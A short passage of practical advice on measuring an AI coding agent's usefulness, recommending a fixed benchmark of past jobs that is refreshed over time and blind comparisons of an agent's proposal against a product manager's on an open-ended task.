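The team should also keep 10 to 20 finished jobs, with the original requests and the code as it was at the time, and run every new model on them. If the success rate rises on new jobs but stays the same on this fixed set, the engineers have probably changed which jobs they delegate. The fixed set needs replacing now and then because the code changes and models may learn the old solutions.

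Forty short jobs won't include much open-ended work, so the team can add its own shadow evaluation. Suppose the product manager is about to spend a week working out which reports should show several currencies. An agent gets the same question, documents and customer complaints, but not the manager's notes. At the end of the week, the accountant and a salesperson read both proposals with the names removed. They say which one they would adopt and what they would have to change first. One comparison is weak evidence of the agent's success rate, but after four or five the team would begin to see whether the same faults recur.
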